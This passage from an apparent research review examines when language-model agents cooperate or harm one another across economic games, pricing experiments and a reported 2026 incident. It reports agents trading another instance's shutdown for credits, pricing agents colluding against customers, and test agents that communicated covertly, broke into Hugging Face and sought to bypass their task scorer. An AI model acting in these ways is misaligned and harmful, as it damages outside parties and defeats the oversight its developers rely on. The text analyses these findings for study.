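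Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) gave language models much the same problem that the households on the lake face. Five agents share 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles by the next, up to 100 tonnes. They can take 10 tonnes each forever, but if they take much more, the fish run out. Most models at the time used up the fish, and even the best kept the stock going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Models did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers asked them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. Newer models may well do better. The agents' failures also seem to come partly from poor arithmetic, and an agent can get the arithmetic wrong however much it depends on the fish.

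### Meeting the same partner again

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tried to measure how much weight an agent gives to another's payoff. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro each ran a firm and chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. If one firm makes *x* and the other makes *y*, the first earns

*x* × (15 − *x* − *y*).

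When each firm considers only its own profit in the current round, both make 5 and earn 25. If both cut output to 3.75, they earn about 28 each. Making one more unit changes a firm's own profit by 15 − 2*x* − *y* and reduces the other firm's profit by *y*, so the weight that would make *x* the best choice is

(15 − 2*x* − *y*) ÷ *y*.

Both firms produced 5 in the first round, which implies that each put a weight of 0 on the other's profit. In the second round, one firm cut its output to 4 while the other stayed at 5, so the first firm's weight was (15 − 8 − 5) ÷ 5, or 0.4. By the fifth round both produced 3.75, and each had a weight of 1, as if it cared about the other's profit as much as its own.

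Yao and colleagues then made one firm raise its output to 5.625. The other responded by producing 5, a little more than the 4.69 that would have earned it the most. This lowered its own earnings by only 0.1 and the defector's by almost 2. When the defector cut its output sharply, the other firm returned to 3.75. In the ninth round one firm's weight fell to 0.6, and in the last round a firm produced the amount that earned it the most.

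Concern for the other firm would probably not vanish in the last round, so the weight looks more like a measure of how much future cooperation was worth. If so, the agents behaved much as the theory of repeated games predicts. But their instructions also mattered. Agents told to think only about the current round didn't cooperate. In a second game, about bidding for a shared resource, agents were told in the prompt that everyone would gain from lower bids and were advised to punish anyone who took advantage. Yao and colleagues show three ten-round trials of that game and trace the weights through individual games, so it is hard to tell how often agents behave this way.

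Smaller models may not respond to repeated meetings with the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared players who kept the same partner with players whose partners changed. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner, who could reward or punish them later. Most of the open-source models cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when their partners changed, even though they had less to gain from cooperating then.

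*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a tournament between two teams of three small models, in which players could end a match and move to a new opponent. The tournament was too small, and the analysis of how players chose whom to play too limited, to show whether being able to replace opponents easily made players less cooperative.

### When agents think they are alike

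An agent might also cooperate because it expects its partner to make the same choice. Two copies of a program that receive the same prompt will usually give similar replies, so if one defects, the other probably will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since neither copy's choice causes the other's.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and four other games. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, as a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten replies for every decision. When the prompt for the prisoner's dilemma didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4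 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

Some models treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice as the agent. Kundu and colleagues found that the usual assumption was that the partner would otherwise defect, whatever the agent chose. In the game with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, cooperating then earns 3 times the score on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when the score is above a third. If the agent instead assumes that a partner that doesn't match its choice will do the opposite, cooperating is better only when the score is above 71 per cent.

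In their written reasoning, the models nearly always mentioned their own gain and rarely mentioned the total for both players. Similarity only makes an agent doubt that it can defect without its partner doing the same. It doesn't give the agent a stake in its partner, whose losses still don't affect it. If only one of two similar agents could harm the other, that agent would have no matching choice to worry about, and this reason for restraint would disappear.

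The models' behaviour wasn't entirely calculated either. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that came from random noise, and three models cooperated when the prompt said a score existed but was unavailable. Some cooperated much less when the prompt presented the same information as a measure of difference rather than similarity. Perhaps any mention of similarity suggests to a model that the researcher wants it to cooperate.

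### Letting another agent be shut down

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, let agents profit from something closer to destructive harm. They told each model that it was one of many instances on a platform where every instance had to pay 10 credits a round for its computing. The platform would permanently shut down any instance whose balance fell below zero. The model then chose which jobs it and another instance would do. In some rounds, it could earn 100 extra credits by leaving the other instance unable to pay. In other rounds, it could let itself be shut down so that the other instance would get 10,000 credits.

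Perrault and Wilder also varied how they described the other instance. Sometimes it was the model's own "continuation", with the same memory up to that point, and sometimes a "fork", with exactly the same memory but a different name. It could also be a different model, perhaps one with similar goals or capabilities.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually refused to let the other instance be shut down in exchange for 100 credits, but it often allowed this when the other instance was its own continuation or a different model with similar capabilities. It was also often willing to be shut down itself if its continuation would gain, but almost never for anyone else, including a fork. It seems to have added its own balance to its continuation's and accepted the shutdown of either instance if the total rose, so the continuation's closeness to the model made it less safe.

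When Perrault and Wilder told Sol that future partners would see its choices, it valued the other instance's credits more highly and gave up more of the tasks it preferred. But it was no less willing to let the other instance be shut down. This resembles the superficial cooperation that Barclay worried about. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol, and its choices about shutdown also changed little when they were public.

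Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 valued other instances' credits as much as its own, refused to let others be shut down, and accepted its own shutdown to keep them running. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to lose an instance that spent its spare credits on video games. Making its choices public had little effect, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that Fable mostly wasn't cooperating for its own advantage. Its behaviour changed somewhat when they told it that it was in a repeated test scored on average credits. It favoured copies of itself when dividing credits, but also became more willing to let them be shut down for a gain.

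None of these experiments with language models both controls how much an agent loses when its partner does badly and lets the agent profit from harming that partner. Perrault and Wilder come closest, but telling a model that another instance has similar goals doesn't establish how much the model would lose without that instance. The credits were also fictional, and a model playing a part in a story may choose differently when a real service is at risk.

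### Incentives, imitation or training to be agreeable

A language model might avoid harming its partner because it has calculated that harm would leave it worse off itself. It might also be copying what people in its training text would do, or its developers might have trained it to be agreeable to everyone. These explanations often predict the same behaviour while the model needs its partner, but different behaviour once it no longer does.

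If models followed incentives alone, multiplying every payoff by ten would not change their behavior, because the gain and loss from harm would grow by the same factor. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, using five models, ten payoff scales, five languages and 10,000 ten-round games. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty in the game was above 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative".

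People also behave differently when more money is at stake, so responding to the scale doesn't make a model less rational than a person. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, which may have given the models something to consider besides the numbers. But the results mean that a cooperation rate from one game, at one scale and in one language, is a poor guide to what a model will do elsewhere.

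The evidence that AI agents cooperate as people do is mixed. Groups of models can roughly match human cooperation rates even when individual agents follow different rules from people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in place of the people in an earlier experiment, in which hundreds of players on a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The model that came closest to the human results, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. On a grid of 625 players, it cooperated 29 per cent of the time on average, against 37 per cent for people. But individual agents varied much less than people did, and they responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done.

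Models may also imitate what people have written about games instead of how people play them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that language models have learned from economics textbooks as well as from accounts of how people behave. The textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma played only once is to defect, and most of Kundu and colleagues' models did so when the prompt didn't mention similarity. That would be unlikely if training had simply made them agreeable. Agreeableness better explains the small models that cooperated whether or not they would meet their partner again, and it may partly explain Fable's generosity.

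A better test would directly set the agent's stake in its partner's welfare. Suppose an agent can gain 3 credits by doing 10 credits of damage to its partner, and the experimenter pays it a fraction of whatever the partner has left. An agent that follows incentives should stop doing harm once that fraction passes 0.3, regardless of how the scenario is described. An imitator might choose correctly in a familiar prisoner's dilemma but not when the same numbers appear in an unfamiliar story. An agreeable model might refuse to do harm even at a fraction of zero, but do it at 0.6 if the user seemed to want it.

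Perrault and Wilder suggest further comparisons. If an agent helps only when future partners will know about it, it is probably protecting its reputation. If an agent treats a "continuation" better than a "fork" with the same memory, self-interest is unlikely to be the reason, since both would be equally useful to it. A gift of more enjoyable work is better evidence of concern than a gift of credits, because the recipient can't use the work to repay the giver.

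Asking the models for their reasons isn't enough to explain their behaviour. Perrault and Wilder compared GLM's full written reasoning with its choices and found that most changes in its behaviour appeared alongside the expected reason. But several changes in Sol's behaviour hardly appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. GLM mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19 per cent of ordinary runs. Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses overall, but it may have suspected this without saying so.

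### Keeping prices high together

Two agents that have reason to avoid harming each other may do so at a third party's expense. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. They instructed each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents couldn't communicate, but each saw the other's past prices. The researchers ran the market 42 times for 300 periods each, using two versions of the instructions.

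We can calculate from their demand formula that both firms would charge about 1.47 if each considered only the current period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

| Price | Profit of each firm | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 22 | 72 |
| 1.92 | 34 | 33 |

At the higher price, the two firms together gain about 23 and their customers lose about 39. A firm that undercut its rival at that price could earn 41 for one period. If the rival then cut its own price for good, both would earn 22 per period again. Undercutting would therefore gain the firm about 7 once and cost it about 11 in every later period.

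In Fish and colleagues' experiment, prices and profits rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. The instructions that stressed long-run profit led to higher prices than those that mentioned selling more by charging less, and total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

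The agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. A few of the plans they wrote between periods mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods. The likely sanction therefore restrained each agent, even though it had no direct stake in its rival's profit.

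Like Weisel and Shalvi's pairs, who lied together to get more money from the experimenters, the pricing agents treated each other well at an outsider's expense. Unlike the pairs, the pricing agents may not have broken any rules. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), competition law generally treats high prices as collusion only if there is an agreement, and agents that just watch each other's prices may never make one.

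Pricing software seems to have had similar effects in real markets. It became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted it but not after only one had. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, since a program that only helped a station judge demand should have raised its margin even if its rival had none. But the stations didn't disclose what they used, so Assad and colleagues had to infer which ones had adopted the software from sudden changes in their pricing.

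*Who Leads and Who Collects* also describes a 2022 study by Leon Musolff, who found price changes on Amazon consistent with unspoken collusion between sellers. But faster pricing can raise prices without collusion. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay found that when only some sellers adopt faster technology, every seller's prices rise. A slow seller has little reason to cut its price if a fast rival will match the cut within minutes. Most of this pricing software is much simpler than a language model. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and a large Chinese second-hand marketplace have begun to use generative AI for pricing, but they do not report how it has affected prices.

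### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which tests advanced AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR inferred that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked, not to steal the answers. This motive is less certain than the attack itself, because the investigators relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to examine over a thousand very long transcripts.

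Like members of a price-fixing cartel, the agents helped each other while harming an outsider, in this case a company that had no part in their test. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, in order to learn something useful to the others.

But the incident doesn't test whether interdependence caused the cooperation, because nobody varied how much the agents needed each other. Many of them had impossible tasks and wanted the same way to bypass the scorer, so sharing information could have helped each of them even if none cared about the others. Perrault and Wilder point out that the agents may instead have valued the group's success for its own sake, or may have found it easy to cooperate because they were largely copies of one another. Telling these explanations apart would require comparable agents whose goals conflicted, or who gained nothing from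 what the others learned.

The incident is also a poor test of whether mutual need would have protected Hugging Face. The agents had little or no stake in the company, because their scores didn't depend on how it fared afterwards.

### What AI systems still need from people

AI systems as a whole depend on people far more than those agents depended on Hugging Face. The factories that make advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan, rely on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. If people stopped making chips, existing systems could run for some time, but nothing would replace the chips that failed.

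AI agents also need a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and expected this to more than double by 2030. Many countries can supply that electricity, so no single country gains much leverage from it.

Software already handles many data-centre breakdowns with little human help. In 2024, Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Most stoppages came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, but engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest. Software can route work around a broken processor but can't install a new one, so a data centre would still wear out without technicians or capable robots.

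People also decide which systems to run, give them their tasks and pay for the computing. Agents in Perrault and Wilder's study paid their own upkeep, but only in a simulation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised their own work for several days, but they ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. Of the four things people supply, direction is probably the one agents can go without for longest before something stops working.

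Some AI systems can work for a few hours with almost no human help, but without it they would produce almost nothing over several years. Measured over years, they are far below the level of independence at which Mohseni expects exchange to stop benefiting people. However, a single agent doesn't necessarily lose anything when AI systems in general do badly. For example, an agent that cares only about a task ending tonight has no reason to care whether people will still be making chips next year.
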